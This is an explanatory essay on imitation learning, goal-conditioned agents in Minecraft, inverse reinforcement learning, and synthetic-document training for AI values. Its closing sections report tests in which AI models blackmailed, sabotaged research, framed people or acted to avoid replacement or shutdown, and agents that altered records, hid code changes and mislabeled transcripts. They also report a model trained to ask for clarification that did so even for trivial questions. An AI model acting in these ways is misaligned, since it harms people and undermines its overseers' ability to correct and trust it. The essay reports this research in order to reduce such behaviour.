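One of their tests, Key-to-Door, resembles the waterfall task. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and then has to reach a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The training recordings came from an agent acting at random, which succeeded 3.1% of the time.

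| Method | Success with 1,000 recordings | Success with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning every recording | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning only the successful recordings | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Conditioning on the reward | 71.8% | 94.6% |

The improvement came from using information about outcomes, as the fourth explanation predicts. But conditioning the policy on the reward worked no better than removing the failures from the data and cloning the rest.

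Conditioning can have an advantage when data are scarce, because the policy also learns from the less successful recordings. In the Atari game Breakout, the conditioned policy reached 268% of a professional player's score, compared with 139% for cloning everything and at most 108% for cloning only the best recordings. It had no clear advantage over cloning everything in two of the other three games.

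### Skill and luck

The main objection to conditioning on results is that it confuses skill with luck. *Decision Transformer* follows Bayes' rule, as in the waterfall example. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy as each action's usual probability multiplied by how strongly the action is associated with the target score. An action that reached the target by luck gets the same boost as one that reached it reliably.

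*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or try one of two gambles. The recordings contain each choice equally often. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. In two thirds of the recordings that earned exactly 1, the agent took the sure reward, and in the other third it took this gamble. A policy asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data can't fix this, because the policy has learned the correct frequencies.

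"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that a policy told its goal can reliably reach it only if knowing that a recording reached that goal gives no extra information about how the world responded to the actions. Its method, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did but don't help predict the world's response. It then labels each recording with its group's average reward instead of its own. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.00 in a gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

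Pouring water in Minecraft reliably makes a waterfall, while finding a natural one depends on luck. Suppose the goal is an image of a waterfall, and players had built only 20% of the waterfalls in view at the end of recordings. A policy given this goal would pour water in about a fifth of its episodes. In the rest, it would look for a waterfall, much as the original BASALT baseline did.

A careless action can also succeed by luck, so conditioning on a good result may do little to make the agent more cautious. In the earlier example of clearing out old drafts, deleting without asking turns out well 95% of the time, and asking first always does. If engineers condition the agent on a good result, the probability that it asks first rises only from 2% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95), or about 2.1%.

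### Policies that ignore their goal

A policy may also fail to use its goal. Operators often record one task many times in the same scene, so a robot policy can infer the task from the camera image alone. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies without instructions. In three of the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark, where each scene has one task, these policies succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92% to 98.8% for policies that received instructions. In the fourth part, where the same scene fits several tasks, the policies without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for those with instructions.

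An instruction can't add more information about the action than the policy still lacks about the instruction after seeing the scene. So if the scene already makes the task clear, using the instruction doesn't lower the training loss. Lian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favors internal features the network can use to predict the instruction. This raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% in simulated scenes unlike the training data.

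*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in Minecraft. The team adapted OpenAI's VPT agent to follow goals by labeling stretches of play with short clips of how each one ended. A second model translated written instructions into the same form as the clips. The resulting agent, also called STEVE-1, often did what players usually do instead of following its instruction.

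They countered this with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generators. It runs the policy with and without the goal and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{score}(a) = (1+\lambda)\, f(a \mid \text{goal}) - \lambda\, f(a)$$

Here *f* is the policy's raw score for an action, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the agent can either pour or not, and the goal raises the probability of pouring from 0.1% to 1%. Guidance with λ = 1 raises it to 9%, and λ = 2 to 51%. STEVE-1 did best with λ between 5 and 7, where it collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without guidance. Guidance can't help if the goal doesn't change the policy's action probabilities, and too much guidance could make an agent pour before it reaches a good ledge.

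STEVE-1 also struggled when a goal required an earlier step. It almost never succeeded when told only to build a tower or make wooden planks. The researchers had to identify the missing step and ask for it first. Telling STEVE-1 to gather dirt before building a tower raised its success rate to 50%, and telling it to gather logs before making planks raised the rate to 70%.

### Planning the next few frames

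A planner could supply those intermediate steps. *Act2Goal* (2025) argues that a policy given only the final image can't distinguish actions that make progress from actions that merely fit local patterns in the demonstrations, so it adds a model that predicts what should happen in between. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a goal-conditioned cloned policy solved 41 of 96 episodes of PushT, a simulated pushing task, while a search that started from the same demonstrations solved 80. The policy was a weak baseline because it executed 30 steps at a time without checking the result.

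The most relevant test is the October 2026 study by Ryu and colleagues, which ran a planning agent called Mirror on the BASALT tasks. Mirror's *video planner*, a model with 14 billion parameters, takes the last few seconds of video from the agent's view and generates the next 1.6 seconds. It was trained on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft play and then on videos of people doing the BASALT task. A second, smaller model works out which key presses and mouse movements would produce the generated frames. After the agent acts, the planner plans again from where the agent ended up.

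The smaller model can learn without any recordings of human actions. It starts by guessing, then trains on what its actions do. For example, until it learns to pour, the bucket stays full, so the planner keeps proposing frames in which the water comes out. Random noise in the agent's actions eventually produces the right click, and the smaller model learns what that click does. After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed the other learned agents on two tasks.

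Ryu and colleagues found that the planner often gave up on a goal after repeated failures and skipped ahead to a later step. They prevented this with guidance much like STEVE-1's, which for the BASALT tasks exaggerated the difference between the planner and a less specialized version of it. A longer memory also helped, because planners with a short memory often repeated the same mistake.

The agents were tested in the 11 worlds of the 2022 competition. An attempt at a waterfall counted as a success if the agent placed the water and the last frame showed the waterfall, whatever it looked like.

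| Agent | Approach | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Video planner, no recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror | Video planner, recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned VPT agent | Behavioral cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | Cloned VPT agent with search | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS, 2022 entry | Reward inferred from demonstrations | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
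| VIPER | Reward from a video model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | Follows a goal | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GROOT | Follows a goal | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | Follows a goal | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | Follows a goal | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | Scripts | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

With 11 worlds, 36% is four successes and 45% is five. The 95% confidence interval for four successes runs from about 11% to 69%. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would still score zero in 11 worlds about 9% of the time, so any single zero in the table is weak evidence. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for all eight zeros from the other learned agents.

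### Why Mirror succeeded where the other agents failed

Four of the agents that scored 0% on the waterfall task accept goals, so a goal input alone was not enough to complete it. Ryu and colleagues say that these agents struggled to follow the task description, and they attribute the failures of the cloned agent, UniTeam and KAIROS to drift. They did not report how often each agent poured the water. An agent like the 2022 cloned baseline, which emptied its bucket and then wandered off, would score zero here because it didn't take the picture, even though it poured.

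A second test compared giving written commands to a cloned policy with giving them to Mirror's planner. It used ten commands, such as "chop down the tree", and ran each one ten times. The cloned policy succeeded 3% of the time. With the planner, the agent succeeded 71% of the time using an action model trained on human recordings, 64% using one that had taught itself, and 42% using one trained only on random movements. The planner had already learned what chopping down a tree looks like, so the action model only had to reproduce the next few frames.

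Practice in the game can't be the main reason Mirror succeeded with the waterfall, because the version that learned from recorded actions did at least as well without that practice. Replanning is a plausible reason, but nobody tested the same system without it. Mirror's planner is also very large and has a memory, both of which should help if the second explanation is right.

The planner is also trained by imitation, and its training weights every frame equally, just as behavioral cloning weights every step equally. It may still have learned to pour because the water stays visible in many later frames, even though the pour is a single step in a list of actions. Predicting video therefore gives more weight to actions with lasting visible effects.

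It also leaves out some of the filler. In two Atari games, Mirror followed plans from an expert program and outscored the expert by 10% and 25%. The expert kept pressing "fire" when no shot could come out, and those presses didn't show in the video, so Mirror didn't copy them. But an important action may also leave no visible trace. Pressing Escape to end a BASALT episode left none, so the researchers had to represent it with a gray screen.

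Replanning can correct drift only if the planner can produce a good plan from the state the agent has reached. The Minecraft recordings included players' mistakes and recoveries, but the expert recordings for the robot and Atari tasks did not, so Ryu and colleagues had to add recoveries with DAgger.

No learned agent, including Mirror, could build an animal pen or a village house. Mirror's planner also couldn't manage the hour-long task of obtaining a diamond on its own, so the researchers wrote a program to give it one subgoal at a time. Trained with recorded actions, Mirror then obtained a diamond in 5.5% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, the best earlier agent trained on recordings alone. Trained without recorded actions, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes but never obtained a diamond. The program chose each subgoal by working backward from the diamond through the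 game's recipes, so engineers again supplied the list of necessary steps.

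## What rare choices show about a person's values

A waterfall or a diamond is easy to name as a goal, even if the steps toward it are hard to describe. A person's values are much harder to write down, so some researchers hope machines can infer them from what people do. But the choices that reveal a value most clearly may be as rare as the act of pouring the water to make a waterfall.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

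*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that more than one reward usually explains the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

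People don't always choose the best option, so later methods allow for some randomness. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the probability of a whole path ζ rises exponentially with its total reward *R*:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}}$$

If one route's reward is 1 higher than another's, a driver is 2.7 times as likely to take it. A reward of zero everywhere would make all routes equally likely, so it no longer fits drivers who prefer some routes to others.

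Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. It inferred how much the drivers disliked turns and various kinds of road, then used the start and destination of other trips to predict their routes. On average, the predicted route covered 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

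Inferring a reward is attractive for the waterfall task because one reward can explain many different actions. Someone who wants a waterfall has a reason to climb, to pour and then to step back for the picture. A learner that had inferred this reward and could predict how water behaves in the game would plan to pour, even if few of the recorded steps were pours.

### One choice against ten thousand

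Suppose a machine is trying to learn whether a person values honesty. One hypothesis is that they do, and the other is that they tell the truth only because it is usually the easiest thing to say. Both hypotheses predict 10,000 ordinary choices equally well, such as telling a colleague when a meeting starts. Then the person sells a used car, and the buyer asks whether it has ever been in a crash. It has, nobody else knows, and admitting it will lower the price by $2,000. The first hypothesis gives a 95% probability that the person tells the truth, and the second gives 5%.

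The seller tells the truth. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses become

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{convenient} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{convenient})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{convenient})}$$

Ordinary choices don't change the odds that the person is honest, but the car sale multiplies them by 19, which is 2.9 nats of evidence. The car sale alone raises the probability a machine assigns to the person being honest from 50% to 95%.

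To an imitator, the car sale is one example in about 10,000. A policy that gives the person's actual choice there a probability of 5% instead of 95% has an average loss only 0.0003 nats higher. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore seems much better suited to rare choices than cloning, but only if both hypotheses are almost exactly right about everything else.

Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts that honest people seldom say "I'm fine" on a bad day, but this person often does, out of politeness. As a result, the convenient hypothesis predicts the ordinary choices better by an average of 0.001 nats each, which is the difference between giving an action a probability of 50% and 50.05%. Over 10,000 choices, this adds up to 10 nats, which outweighs the 2.9 nats from the car sale. The machine therefore favors the convenient hypothesis by about 1,200 to 1.

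The errors add up to this much only if they consistently favor the same hypothesis. If each error were equally likely to favor either hypothesis, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1 nats. But more data doesn't remove consistent errors. With 100,000 ordinary choices and ten car sales, an honest seller would supply about 26 nats of evidence for honesty on average, against 100 nats of error, so the machine would be even more certain of the wrong answer.

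An engineer could prevent this mistake by having both hypotheses use the same model of small talk, so that its errors cancel, but they would need to know in advance which choices involve honesty.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that models the person as pursuing the goal could predict every day correctly, but minor errors in how it models the plan could bring it below 99%. The system that is wrong about the person's values would then have the better prediction score.

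They consider the objection that someone working toward a goal behaves differently in detail from someone who enjoys the work, so the right account should predict those details better. They reply that a model of the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict best. At the time, the language models that best predicted the next word ignored the tree structure linguists find in sentences, and models built around that structure did worse.

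Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it would take. When she finished, the model attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned only to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

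A person's lack of information can mislead a model in the same way. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the most common models of how people's preferences lead to their behavior are all misspecified, because the true relationship is much more complex.

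Steinhardt and Evans suggest one possible remedy, which is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrate on getting those right. Identifying them is the same problem as finding the decisive steps in an agent's run, where using uncertainty, outcomes or a capable model's judgment often gave different results.

### Values or mistakes?

Even a perfect record of behavior would leave a harder problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including any biases. A machine observes only the behavior, and many combinations of reward and planner produce exactly the same behavior. Applied to the car seller, they include these:

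| What the seller wants | How the seller chooses | What a machine serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest, among other things | Fairly well, with ordinary human biases | Help the seller tell the truth |
| To do exactly what they did | Perfectly | Copy the seller |
| Nothing | The same way whatever they want | Anything |
| The opposite of the first row | As badly as the first row's seller chooses well | Lie on the seller's behalf |

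Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. Given a description of the seller's behavior, a few lines of code produce the accounts in the second and third rows, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The fourth account is the first with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally simple. The first is probably more complex than the second and third because it has to specify every human bias and its strength, though this part of the argument is a conjecture.

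This result also applies to rare choices. The car sale favored honesty by 19 to 1 because both hypotheses included the assumption that people tend to do what they value. Without that assumption, the seller might have wanted to lie and told the truth by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her call fits both motives, although they are opposites. If Alice knew Bob's cards, we could infer her motive from her choice, but only by still assuming that she was choosing sensibly.

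People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behavior. A machine would need these assumptions too. For example, Steinhardt and Evans's second model assumes that waiting until the last day may be a weakness instead of a preference. A few such assumptions might let a machine infer the rest from data, but a mistaken one could make it confidently wrong about what people want.

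The other main reply is to use more kinds of evidence. Shah and colleagues argue that a reward written by a designer should count as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definitive statement of it. They also list demonstrations and comparisons as sources of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the person and the robot as partners who both earn the person's reward, although the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. The person therefore has a reason to show the robot informative cases instead of typical ones.

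Stated reasons and corrections can help distinguish between motives that could explain the same choice. If Alice says she called for the money, that is useful evidence, provided people usually mean what they say about such things. But a seller who is honest only because it is convenient would also claim to value honesty. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Learning from corrections also requires assuming that the person noticed the problem and knew a better action.

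### What most people do at a stop sign

Common behavior can also differ from the rule people are supposed to follow. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a test of a new version of Tesla's driving software, which learned from videos of human drivers. During the drive, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). According to Musk, Tesla specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. It still slowed at one stop sign on that drive without stopping completely.

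If Elluswamy's figure is right, a policy that imitated drivers perfectly would stop fully at one sign in 200, and one that always took its most probable action would never stop fully. More data and better sensors would not change this. Giving full stops more weight in training would change it, but each would need 199 times the weight of any other example for the policy to stop fully half the time.

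Inverse reinforcement learning would not recover the rule either. Under Ziebart and colleagues' model, odds of 199 to 1 mean that drivers' reward for rolling through is 5.3 units higher than for stopping. That may be a fair estimate of what drivers want when they are in a hurry and the road looks clear, but it doesn't show whether they would want a robot taxi to do the same on a street where their children play. In Tesla's case, the decision about rolling through came from regulators, not from the recordings.

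### An assistant that should question a purchase

Shah and colleagues use a less clear-cut case to explain why they created BASALT. A user asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realizing that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, or might even refuse. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate, so Shah and colleagues want the AI to learn this from people.

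Such situations would be rare in a log of ordinary purchases. One remedy is to write many examples in which the assistant asks, but this can make it ask when it doesn't need to. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an early attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model asked all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

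If nearly all the examples have the form "in situation X, do Y", the model can reduce its loss by learning to do Y in every situation. The necklace example therefore needs to appear alongside many others in which the user can afford the purchase and the assistant simply makes it.

### Writing the rare choices

Developers of language models can have a model write examples of rare choices instead of waiting for them to appear in the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on web text. For one version, about 1% of the training data was synthetic stories, news articles and textbook chapters about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, often after considering a worse action.

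They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help the AI, for example by keeping it from being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in about two thirds of the scenarios.

| Training data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
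| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing the discussion of AI, and it helped just as much in situations the documents had not covered. Much of the effect remained after the models were trained as chat assistants. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout.

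These results are encouraging for rare choices, since 1% of the data changed behavior substantially. But each question made the choice explicit and listed both options. An agent clearing out old drafts has to notice for itself that it should stop and ask before deleting them. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simplistic and that their models are much less capable than the best ones.

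### Examples with reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a harder test at Anthropic. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of additional training:

| Additional training examples | Amount | Harmful actions |
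|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI passes up a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model in the second row was trained on about 10,000 examples of the right choice in situations much like the test, but it improved only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples should show why an action is right. The last row supports this, because its examples contain no temptation for the AI. Instead, the user faces the dilemma and the AI explains how to think about it.

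However, the responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reasons themselves. In the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reasons more directly, in an experiment that closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They trained two copies of a language model on the same stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for either affordable or American things. Before this, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by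 pro-American values. After both stages of training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies had been trained on the same cheese preferences, so the difference came from the explanations.

They then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The documents and demonstrations of good behavior in ordinary conversations together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these reductions, though one of the models did about as well without the documents when it had enough demonstrations that included reasoning.

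In all these experiments, people or other models supplied the explanation. The training can therefore avoid inferring values from behavior, but only if the developers already know which values they want and can describe them.

### Does the training carry over?

OpenAI tried Tice and colleagues' approach on a much more capable model and got a weaker result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of their synthetic documents, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On Tice and colleagues' questions, documents about good behavior still helped and documents about bad behavior still did harm, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of documents mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as a model trained on neither.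 When tested as agents, all three models scored about the same on average.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may simply have drawn the model's attention to AI misbehavior. Its experiment left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so it did not test the combination of documents and demonstrations that worked for Li and colleagues. The two results may therefore be compatible.

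The Google DeepMind team combined documents and demonstrations. Chat examples improved Gemini 3 Flash's behavior on all four of its safety tests, and adding documents often helped further. But the early versions trained on documents could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A model that can explain why it should ask before making an expensive purchase may still make one without asking.

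Explaining the rules doesn't always help either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports results for an open-weight OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on three versions of a set of written rules. None of the trained models gave egregiously misaligned answers, but subtly misaligned answers rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%. The version that grounded the rules in values produced the highest rate. These figures include answers that a grader marked as politically sensitive, so they may overstate the harm.

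Alternatively, the model can consult its principles each time it answers. In *Reflect* (2026), the model drafts a response and then reasons explicitly about written principles, with no additional training. The paper reports that this method is particularly good at reducing rare but serious violations. The method could help in the necklace example, as long as the assistant knows about the rent.

A model that passes tests of one rare choice may still behave badly in others. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* argues that a model may learn mainly the values that come up often early in training. It also considers that a model might learn most of its intended values but make exceptions where breaking them earns a lot of reward. Such a model would tell the truth in 10,000 ordinary conversations but lie in a rare case where lying is highly rewarded.

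Anthropic's models show why developers need to test situations unlike the training examples. After training on situations similar to the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Case studies Anthropic published in summer 2026, after results on the blackmail tests had improved, found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.
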